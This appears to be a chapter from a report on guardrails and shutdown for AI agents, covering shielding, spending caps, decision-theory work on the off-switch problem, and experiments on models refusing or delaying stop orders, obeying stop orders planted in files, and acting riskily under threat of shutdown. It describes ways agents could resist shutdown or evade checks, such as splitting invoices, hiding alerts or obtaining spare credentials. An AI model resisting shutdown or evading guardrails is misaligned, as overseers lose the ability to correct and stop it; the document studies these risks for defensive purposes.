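A software agent takes separate actions, such as making a payment or deleting a file, whereas a car's speed varies continuously. Shielding checks each action the agent proposes against a formal rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* for systems that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

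One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The designers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or what must happen next, and supply a simplified model of how the tank behaves. A program then treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move, and works out the states from which the valve can still be operated without breaking a rule. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

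If the valve opens at 94 litres, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit, which is not written in the rules, follows from the delay before the system can reverse its last action, as did the 30 metres in the braking example.

Alshiekh and colleagues propose two places for a shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. For an AI agent, the equivalents are hiding a tool from it and refusing its request to use the tool. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that the system will keep to the rules. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the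 shield's model. These guarantees no longer apply if the real environment doesn't fit the model, for example if a tank fills faster than the model allows.

### Stopping distance in software

Delay matters for software too. If an agent makes 50 transactions a second and a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent completes 50 × 600 = 30,000 transactions in that time. If each transaction takes two seconds to process, another 100 are under way when the person stops the agent.

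Software has no momentum, so most of this "stopping distance" comes from the delay in responding. An operator can shorten it by slowing the agent down. At 100 transactions a minute, the agent would complete only 1,000 in the same ten minutes. A guardrail could also suspend the agent after 1,000 transactions until a person has reviewed them. At full speed, the agent would reach that limit in 20 seconds and then make no more transactions for the rest of the person's ten minutes.

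Suspending the agent is a good fallback only if waiting does no harm. If the guardrail blocks an agent halfway through moving a database, the database may be left unusable. The guardrail should therefore check that a backup exists before the move begins, so that the old database can always be restored.

### What carries over to agents built on language models

The invoice agent's spending limit can be proved to hold. The state is the total that the agent has paid today, and an action is safe if it leaves that total at or below €20,000. The total starts at zero, and the program refuses any payment that would take it over the limit, so it can never exceed €20,000. The proof does not depend on what the language model writes, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word of the model's output.

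The proof depends on the program around the model. Suppose an agent with a €20,000 budget has spent €19,000 and requests two payments of €900 at the same moment. If the program checks both payments before updating the total, both pass and the total reaches €20,800. The check and the update therefore have to happen as a single step. Every payment must also go through the check, including payments by other agents that share the budget.

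A proof also covers only the rule as written. In the earlier example, the fraudster still received €19,200 in a day even though the limit worked as written.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, by Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, applies the same framework to conversations, where it is much harder to use. The state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the dialogue so far, the model's internal workings and the condition of its tools, and a program cannot measure all of that. For a robot that helped adults with autism practise small talk at home, the researchers used a camera and microphone to judge whether it was a good time to start. Background noise and family interruptions made the judgement unreliable.

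Predicting what happens next is also harder in a conversation, because no law predicts how an upset person will answer the way physics predicts a car's braking distance. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest that a second model could simulate likely replies. Those simulations might catch some bad turns in a conversation, but they cannot prove that none will occur.

Someone also has to write the rule. A finance manager can state a spending limit exactly, but a rule such as "be empathetic" needs a measure and a threshold. In an example from Ramnauth and colleagues, a program estimates the user's frustration at 0.82 out of 1 and scores the model's draft reply at 0.21 for empathy. The rule requires at least 0.50 when frustration is high, so the program rejects the draft. The comparison is exact, but both scores are estimates and a designer chose the threshold. The right rule can also change within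 a conversation. In schools where the team used a robot to help upset children calm down, an open-ended question that suits a calm child could unsettle an agitated one.

Koch proposes that companies write each control in a fixed form that specifies who is acting, what they are doing, to which resource and under what condition. The form also records the decision, the evidence to keep and the person or department responsible. For the supplier list, the purchasing department would be responsible for the rule and keep a signed record of each decision. The form makes clear who is accountable for a rule, even if the rule itself remains vague.

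### Checking the answer or checking the action

Many guardrails check what a model has written. Ramnauth and colleagues consider this weaker than limiting which actions the system can take, because the check may come after the system has entered an unsafe state. For example, the invoice agent might pay a fraudster and then report "Invoice processed". A filter on the report would pass it as harmless, and the payment would already have been made.

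A model's text is also a poor guide to its actions. Koch cites research showing that models that write safe text do not reliably use tools safely. A check on the payment request uses the amount and account number in the request itself, regardless of what the model has written about them.

A check can still work after the model has finished writing, provided it comes before the text takes effect. The system that Ramnauth and colleagues built tests each complete reply before the user receives it. If the reply fails, the system has the model generate another or uses a prepared response. The researchers do not claim an absolute guarantee, because the test relies on estimates of what the reply means and how the user feels.

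### Exact rules and statistical classifiers

A statistical classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to estimate whether something is dangerous. It can handle rules that nobody can state exactly, but it comes with an error rate instead of a proof. The table shows which kind of check suits different rules for the invoice agent.

| Rule | What the program needs to know | What it can guarantee |
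|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than €20,000 a day. | The total paid so far | The limit holds if every payment goes through the check. |
| Pay only accounts on file. | The account number and the file | No other account receives money, but a false entry in the file gets through. |
| Get approval before paying one supplier more than €5,000 in a day. | Earlier payments to that supplier | Splitting a payment does not avoid approval, unless the supplier appears under two names. |
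| Do not pay fraudulent invoices. | Whether the invoice is genuine | Only an error rate |
| Do not pressure suppliers unfairly. | What the message means to its reader | Only an error rate |

The difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and its misses are independent, an attacker who tries twenty different requests has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Twenty attempts to exceed the spending limit would all fail.

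A fixed rule can be inexact in this sense. The text-matching rules that Yang tested match suspicious wording, which is only a sign of harm, whereas the spending limit directly controls the quantity the company wants to limit.

The two kinds of check work well together because an exact rule caps the worst loss and a classifier can catch some of the fraud below the cap. Koch cites a test in which checks on individual steps reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average. That reduction is useful, but about a third of the harmful actions still got through, so such checks are a poor substitute for a cap.

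Researchers have recently tried to extend exact rules to more of what agents do. Ramnauth and colleagues describe GuardAgent (2024), which turns written safety requirements into code that checks an agent's planned actions. VeriGuard (2025) adds formal verification by specifying and verifying a policy before the agent runs. A monitor then checks each action against that policy. Koch also describes *Policies on Paths*, which evaluates the sequence of actions so far instead of each action alone and so could catch split payments.

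These methods need precise specifications, which take skill to write and become harder to complete as an agent gets more tools. Their guarantees depend on assumptions, such as a limited set of possible actions or a fixed kind of attack. Proving that the code matches the specification does not show that the specification is right. For example, a guardrail proved to allow payments only to suppliers on an approved list will still allow payments to a fraudster who gets onto the list.

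## Whether an AI agent has reason to accept being stopped

The proof that the invoice agent cannot exceed its spending limit holds whatever the agent tries. There is rarely a similar proof that an agent can be stopped, because someone has to notice a problem, reach the right control and find it working. A capable agent could interfere with any of these steps, so it matters whether it would have a reason to. Researchers have studied this mostly with decision theory and simple mathematical models of agents.

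In this work, words such as "prefer" describe behaviour. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first over the second. The arguments do not require an agent to fear shutdown or have any feelings.

### Why most goals favour staying on

An agent sent to fetch coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch helps it succeed, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same is true of an agent trying to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful.

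The argument applies only to an agent that can foresee a shutdown, can influence whether it happens, and would achieve more of its goal by continuing to run. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system the argument does not cover. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down, and it could not prevent them from doing so.

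Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that respect for what people want could outweigh the usefulness of staying on. Concluding that an agent will resist shutdown because staying on would be useful therefore requires assumptions about all of its goals and how it weighs them.

Some researchers have tried to show that resistance to shutdown follows from the way agents learn. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Many different sets of values would have produced the same behaviour in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, a set that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the value of being off with the value of a state the agent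 can keep returning to. If there are many such states, most of the possible sets of values favour carrying on.

This makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce each set of values, which Thorstad finds implausible. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if they have never seen one, and current AI models also apply what they learn to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the related objection to an earlier proof by Turner and colleagues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is a poor guide to what it will do.

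The general argument explains how an AI system could come to resist shutdown without anyone intending it, but not how likely a real system is to do so. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI would be hard to stop on the brink of an existential catastrophe. He expects much less disagreement over whether some future systems will resist in some situations. Some language models have already bypassed a shutdown script to finish a task.

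A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. Soares and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Thorstad, set four conditions for corrigibility: the agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. If an invoice agent hid an alert that would have prompted the accountant to withdraw its payment tool, but later let her withdraw it, the agent would meet the first condition and fail the second.

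### What interruptions teach a learning agent

Stopping an agent while it is still learning can change what it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from the yard and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. The operator stops it at random on half of its trips to the yard and sends it back empty-handed, which earns nothing.

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, values an action partly by what the robot actually does next. Going to the yard leads to 10 points half the time and nothing the other half, so its estimated value settles around 5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator never meant to teach it that. If it found a route to the yard out of the operator's sight, it would learn to prefer that route.

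Q-learning, another standard algorithm, values an action by the best next step available to the robot, even if the robot does something else. In the yard, the best next step is to pick up a box, so the trip keeps its value of 10 and the robot sets out again after each interruption. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it too after a small change.

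*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the result more generally. Off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one way of behaving while following another, can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered. This requires a limit on how often people interrupt, because a robot that never completed a trip would never learn what a box is worth. Each interruption must also count as a change in the robot's action, not as a penalty.

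Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns about its task, but it does not give an agent that understands its off switch any reason to leave the switch working.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine whether uncertainty about what people want gives an agent reason to accept being stopped. In their game, a robot tries to do whatever is worth most to a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

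Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0.

act without asking = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

defer to a human who never errs = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a robot is considering an action, deferring to a human who always judges correctly is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off. The human allows the action if it is good and prevents it if it is bad, so deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure which it is.

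A robot gains from deferring to a human only if the human's choice carries information about whether the robot should act. If the robot treated the switch as a random event, deferring could never beat the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off.

Now suppose the human errs 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

defer = 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.3 × (−20) = 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8

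Deferring is still best, though by much less. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10 and the human errs 30% of the time, deferring yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 and acting yields 10, so by its own estimate the robot does better if it bypasses the human. The table shows how the best option changes with the robot's confidence at this error rate.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer | Best option |
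|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | 0 | −0.8 | Switch off |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 80% | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 5.7 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 7 | Act |

With these payoffs, the robot defers only if its confidence lies between about 46% and 82%, whether or not that confidence is justified. A robot that is wrongly 90% sure will bypass the human just as a well-informed one would, even though people most need the switch when the robot is overconfident.

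The value of deferring also depends on when the human errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a flat rate. The chance that this human allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human wrongly prevents the good action 27% of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 3.4 instead of 1.8.

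Sometimes the robot should bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the loss from uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from, which suggests the problem could be worse for agents with many tools.

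The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it could learn about them in another way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) tested the role of uncertainty in 1,000 simulated cases in which a robot had to learn from a person's imperfect choices. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's wishes never deferred to the person, while robots that also tracked the estimate's uncertainty sometimes did.

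Current training methods may weaken the reason to defer in another way. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers without letting them say that the two can't be compared. A person who cannot rank the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person looks error-prone to an AI agent even if their underlying values are consistent.

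An agent that defers only when its own estimates favour deferring will sometimes disobey. Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that such an agent offers no general guarantee of benefit. For any agent that does not always shut down on request, they can construct a situation with a vigilant human in which the agent does no better than if it had shut down.

### Thornley's three theorems

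The robot in the off-switch game tries to serve the human. Thornley considers agents whose training may have given them some other goal, and he narrows corrigibility to what he calls the shutdown problem. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to keep the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The competence requirement is there because a machine that did nothing would meet the others.

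The first theorem is about when an agent will tamper with the button instead of leaving it alone. If the agent prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing it, and if it prefers what happens after a press, it will try to get them to press it. Thornley proves this for agents that meet six conditions, which include looking at least one step ahead, preferring better odds of a better outcome, and not minding tampering as such.

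An agent with no preference about being shut down would not interfere with the shutdown button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. In Thornley's example, an agent may discover between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and for a given shutdown time it prefers more facts to fewer.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one. It prefers three facts to two when the shutdown is late, so it must also prefer three facts with a late shutdown to three with an early one. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome. At most 6 of the 36 possible pairs are ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

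Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to tamper with its shutdown. An agent is not much use unless it will give up something now for more later, such as the chance to find 50 facts today in exchange for finding 101 tomorrow. Such an agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if that let it find the 101.

Developers could train an agent to avoid tampering, but Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on this. The aversion may be too narrow, because tampering takes many forms. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or enlist another agent. The aversion may also be too weak, so that it holds throughout training but fails when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity. Thornley wrote in 2024 that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule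 out either failure.

Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to stop. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still stop when told to. The request is evidence that carrying on could do harm, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thornley argues that it is hard to build an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him, and that an agent can likewise fall well short of that standard and still heed an urgent warning.

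The objection weakens the conclusion that useful agents will generally resist shutdown. It is less helpful to someone who needs assurance about a particular agent, because they would have to know that the agent gives enough weight to people's wishes. The theorems are most useful as a list of conditions, since an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must fail to meet at least one of them.

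### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley proposes to drop the condition that an agent's preferences are complete. If they are complete, any two options the agent has no preference between are exactly tied, and the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

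Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each shutdown time is. It acts as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down.

Suppose the fact-finding agent is equally likely to shut down early or late, and will find four facts if it shuts down early and eight if it shuts down late. It could spend some of its time blocking the button. It would then find one fewer fact in either case, but the chance of a late shutdown would rise to 90%.

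| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 facts (50%) | 8 facts (50%) | 6.0 |
| Block the button | 3 facts (10%) | 7 facts (90%) | 6.6 |

An ordinary agent compares the overall value of its options and blocks the shutdown button. Thornley's agent only compares outcomes in which shutdown happens at the same time, so it compares early shutdown with early shutdown and late with late. Leaving the button alone is better in both comparisons, so the agent doesn't block it.

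The agent's other goals hardly matter to this argument, which Thornley applies even to an agent that cares only about making paperclips. He therefore offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. But the comparison in the table works only because blocking the button leaves the agent with one fewer fact. Interference usually takes time or computing power, but if it used up nothing, the agent would have no reason to avoid it.

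To train such an agent, developers reduce its reward when it repeatedly chooses the same shutdown time, and they keep it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing at random between shutdown times and working efficiently until whichever one it chooses. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible scores for both randomness and efficiency. However, a grid world is very different from a company's accounts, and these agents could tamper with shutdown in only one simple way.

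One objection is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it had at the start. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself, and so start to care about when it shuts down. Thornley answers that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing plain mint once it has given up mint with chips.

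Thorstad objects that Thornley's training method makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game with two coins lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained by Thornley's method presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered far more coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure does not count this as a loss, because it compares the agent's result only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. Thorstad notes that they are aware of the problem.

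An agent with no preference about when it stops might fail at tasks that require it to keep itself running. For example, an agent responsible for a week-long backup should renew the lease on its own server, but without such a preference it might not. A company could give that job to an ordinary program, but each such exception reduces the benefit of having an agent.

### Ranking obedience above the task

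Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's interest in finishing its work but rank it below obedience. The agent should never block a shutdown the human has ordered or cause one the human has not ordered. They also require that the value of obeying not depend on the task, as with an emergency stop.

Adding a fixed bonus for obeying would not meet these conditions, because any finite bonus is outweighed once enough work is at stake. If the bonus is 25 and each task is worth 10, the agent would stop rather than finish two more tasks, but it would carry on if it could finish three. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 10 is no greater than infinity plus 3, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

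Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of work can then outweigh an order to stop, but the agent can still choose the best way to do the work when there is no such order. ISO sets the same priority for machinery by requiring an emergency stop to override every other function.

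An agent may not learn this ranking from examples. If the training data do not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns to favour whichever was more common, staying on or shutting down, regardless of what the person asks. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the ranking in and learning only the preferences about tasks, but they leave open how to do so.

Some writers consider a shutdown order better suited than most moral rules to be an AI agent's highest priority. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. "Shut down when told" is much clearer, provided that something safe takes over, such as a qualified pilot when an autopilot switches off.

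The ranking assumes that an order has been given and does not cover what the agent does to avoid one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. An invoice agent could obey every order to stop and still ensure that the accountant rarely had grounds to give one.

### Shutdown as the main goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops an older proposal to give an AI system the main goal of shutting down. The system pursues its second goal, useful work, only because it cannot reach the off switch. This is meant as a failsafe in case the system turns out to be more capable than its developers expected.

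Conitzer imagines one sandbox, or closed computing environment, inside another. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any dangerous ability could get out and reach an off switch just outside. The switch could be, for example, a website that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it. If the system gained unrestricted internet access, or could manipulate a person into visiting the site for it, the quickest way to achieve its main goal would be to use that ability to shut itself down.

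*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks shutdown as "fairly safe" but "not very useful", because it shuts down instead of working. Conitzer proposes making the switch hard enough to reach that an ordinary system soon gives up and turns to its work. But people could then come to depend on a system that works for years before it finds a way to reach the switch and shuts down.

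Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who use this method would never create a dangerous system. It rests on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at such an intermediate level before they build a dangerous one.
- That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

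The last assumption is about the developers, and Conitzer doubts they would keep to it. They might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the system went back to work, which would defeat the purpose of the failsafe. The temptation would be greatest when the failsafe had worked, because the developer would then own an expensive system that kept switching itself off. Conitzer's method could provide a warning, but someone would still need the authority and the will to act on it.

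### Controls outside the agent

Thornley's, Benavoli's and Conitzer's remedies all depend on giving an agent particular preferences and knowing that it has them. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have not reached a robust solution. These results therefore support using controls that work whatever the agent prefers. For example, if the bank revokes the invoice agent's credentials, the payments stop even if the agent estimates that it would do better to continue.

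An outside control removes an agent's means of resisting a stop without removing its reason to resist. Thornley's third theorem suggests that a patient agent might prepare well in advance, for example by obtaining a second set of credentials. If an operator first tests the stop after the agent has had months to prepare, the test may come too late.

Guardrails have the same problem. Asking a manager to approve a payment above €5,000 is much the same as deferring in the off-switch game. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that is 90% sure an invoice is genuine, and expects the manager to err 30% of the time, does better by its own estimate if it avoids asking, which it could do by splitting the invoice into smaller payments. Thornley's objections to training against tampering also apply to training the agent not to evade guardrails, because evasion, like tampering, takes many forms.

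An agent may have a stronger motive to resist a shutdown than a guardrail. A guardrail that denies a payment blocks one action, whereas a shutdown prevents everything the agent would have done afterwards, so the agent should be willing to sacrifice more to avoid being shut down. But a guardrail may deny hundreds of actions in a week, and each denial gives the agent another reason to look for a way around the guardrail.

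Whether the agent can find a way around a guardrail depends on the guardrail. Splitting an invoice does not evade a limit on the daily total, but a classifier is more vulnerable. Conitzer notes that developers may not know what a monitor should look for, especially if the AI system tries to avoid detection.

Guardrails can also make shutdown harder to resist by preventing an agent from creating credentials, changing its own permissions, starting copies of itself or editing the alerts that people rely on. A program can enforce these restrictions as exact rules from the agent's first day, before anyone has a reason to stop it.

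## Controlled experiments on stopping and restraining AI agents

There are theoretical reasons why an AI agent might resist being stopped, but only tests can show how often agents do. In laboratory tests, some models have prevented a shutdown they had been told to allow. Other experiments have measured how often agents stop for the wrong person, how much guardrails miss, and how well people supervise agents. The results range from under 1% to over 80%, largely because the tests measure different things.

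### How often models obey an order to stop

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop orders into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. They took 50 tasks from each of three collections: software bugs to fix, command-line jobs, and real developers' sessions with a coding agent. They tested seven models with six differently worded orders at each of ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Every order carried a digital signature. The model could have the signature checked, and could then stop, ask for a delay or refuse.

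On average, the models disobeyed 0.8% of the orders during bug fixing, 1.4% in the developers' sessions and 3.6% in the command-line jobs. Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 11.7% of the orders in the command-line jobs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each disobeyed no more than 0.3% in any collection.

Models sometimes disobeyed an order even after confirming that it was genuine. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed the order. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Some failures were milder than the word "failure" implies. In 18.5% of the cases the researchers classified from these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for a delay.

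In most failures in the other two collections, the model kept issuing commands for its task without refusing to stop or asking for more time. A program that waits for an explicit refusal before cutting an agent off would miss most of these failures.

The wording of the order also mattered. During the command-line jobs, models disobeyed 3.1% of unsigned orders that said a human overseer had requested a halt, but 31.1% of those that said the computing budget was nearly used up, even though these also told the model to stop immediately. Kimi K3 answered one budget order with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Operators should therefore avoid stop orders that resemble deadlines.

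These tests cover only the model's response. The researchers blocked any commands the models issued, and the program running a model may continue after the model agrees to stop, as Joshi's did.

### Stopping for the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to stop. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents with their own email accounts, chat access and command lines, and had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them fail. One was the agent described earlier, which shut down for a stranger who had taken its owner's display name. It had at first detected the impostor by checking the chat service's user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes. In a new private conversation, it had no record of this and accepted the display name as proof of identity.

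That was a single case, so it can't establish a rate. Biyani and colleagues measured one by hiding a stop order in files and query results that the agent read while working. The agent was supposed to ignore the order. The table compares these planted orders with genuine ones in the command-line jobs.

| Model | Disobeyed a signed order | Disobeyed an unsigned order | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
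| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that ignored fewer genuine stop orders mostly obeyed more planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine order and most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted orders and almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With signatures, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine order. A stop command therefore needs authentication, proof that it comes from someone entitled to give it. However, the planted orders were tested without signatures, so the table does not show how many false stops authentication would prevent.

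In these tests, the model decided whether to have the signature checked and how to respond to the result. A program that checked the signature and then revoked the agent's permissions itself would not need the model's cooperation.

Authentication can also lock out the rightful owner. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, posing as their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they confirmed their decision by messaging the account he said was stolen. A real owner whose accounts had been stolen would have had no way to stop them. To avoid this, a company could let any employee pause an agent whose work can safely wait, and require proof of identity only for a shutdown that destroys data.

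An agent's promise to stop is unreliable. Under pressure from a researcher, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied again whenever someone new wrote to it because it had no way to block messages or halt itself.

### Shutdown in scenarios of ordinary work

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in realistic scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful. Each scenario gives the agent a role, a set of tools, a safe way to solve its problem and an incentive to choose a risky one. In one example, an agent that summarises patient records for an overwhelmed hospital could work faster by sending the records to an outside service. A second model judges whether the agent did anything risky.

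On average, the agents took a risky action in 20.9% of the scenarios. The rate was 26.0% where the temptation was to save effort and 15.8% where the agent faced a threat of shutdown or restriction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rate under threat is lower because developers have paid particular attention to shutdown in safety training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

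The 15.8% figure covers any risky action of the kind the scenario was built to tempt the agent into, such as deceiving someone or disclosing private data. It is not the share of shutdowns that agents blocked.

Much of the gap between Chen's 15.8% and the 0.8% to 3.6% that Biyani and colleagues found arises because Biyani's agents had only to obey a direct order, whereas Chen's had to notice without such an order that a tempting action was wrong. Chen's models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also older. In a third kind of test, a model can interfere with its own shutdown and usually has an unfinished task that gives it a reason to do so. The rates from these tests are not interchangeable, and they don't measure how often agents resist in everyday use, because researchers chose the situations.

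Asking a model about its conduct is an even poorer substitute for observing what it does. When Chen and colleagues described the risky actions to GPT-4.1 and asked whether they were ethical, it approved of 3.25% of them, but when it acted as an agent with tools, it took the risky action in 20% of the scenarios.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that its situation was real, it took risky actions in 21.25% of 400 scenarios, compared with 18.75% when they told it the situation was simulated. The difference is only ten scenarios and may be due to chance. If the effect is real, recognisable tests make agents seem slightly safer than they are.

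Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The bug-fixing and command-line transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The developers' sessions, with the stop order included, scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts from real use. Tests built from recorded work were thus harder to distinguish from real use than tests built from invented tasks. The scores do not measure whether the models under test noticed they were being tested, or whether they would have acted differently if they had.

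### Warning of gradual drift

A guardrail that checks each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) describes a simulation in which a check on individual actions never intervened in 3,000 steps, while the agents' behaviour moved further and further from where it started.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor for sequences of steps that each look reasonable but together cause harm, such as a data leak. In their example, an agent has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. It reads customer records, saves them to a working file and emails a summary that still contains raw customer data.

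The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules use these facts to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. From 285 recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori calculated how often agents moved from each level to each of the others in one step. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

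An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, from which the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The monitor can combine these figures to look further ahead:

chance of a violation within two steps = 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

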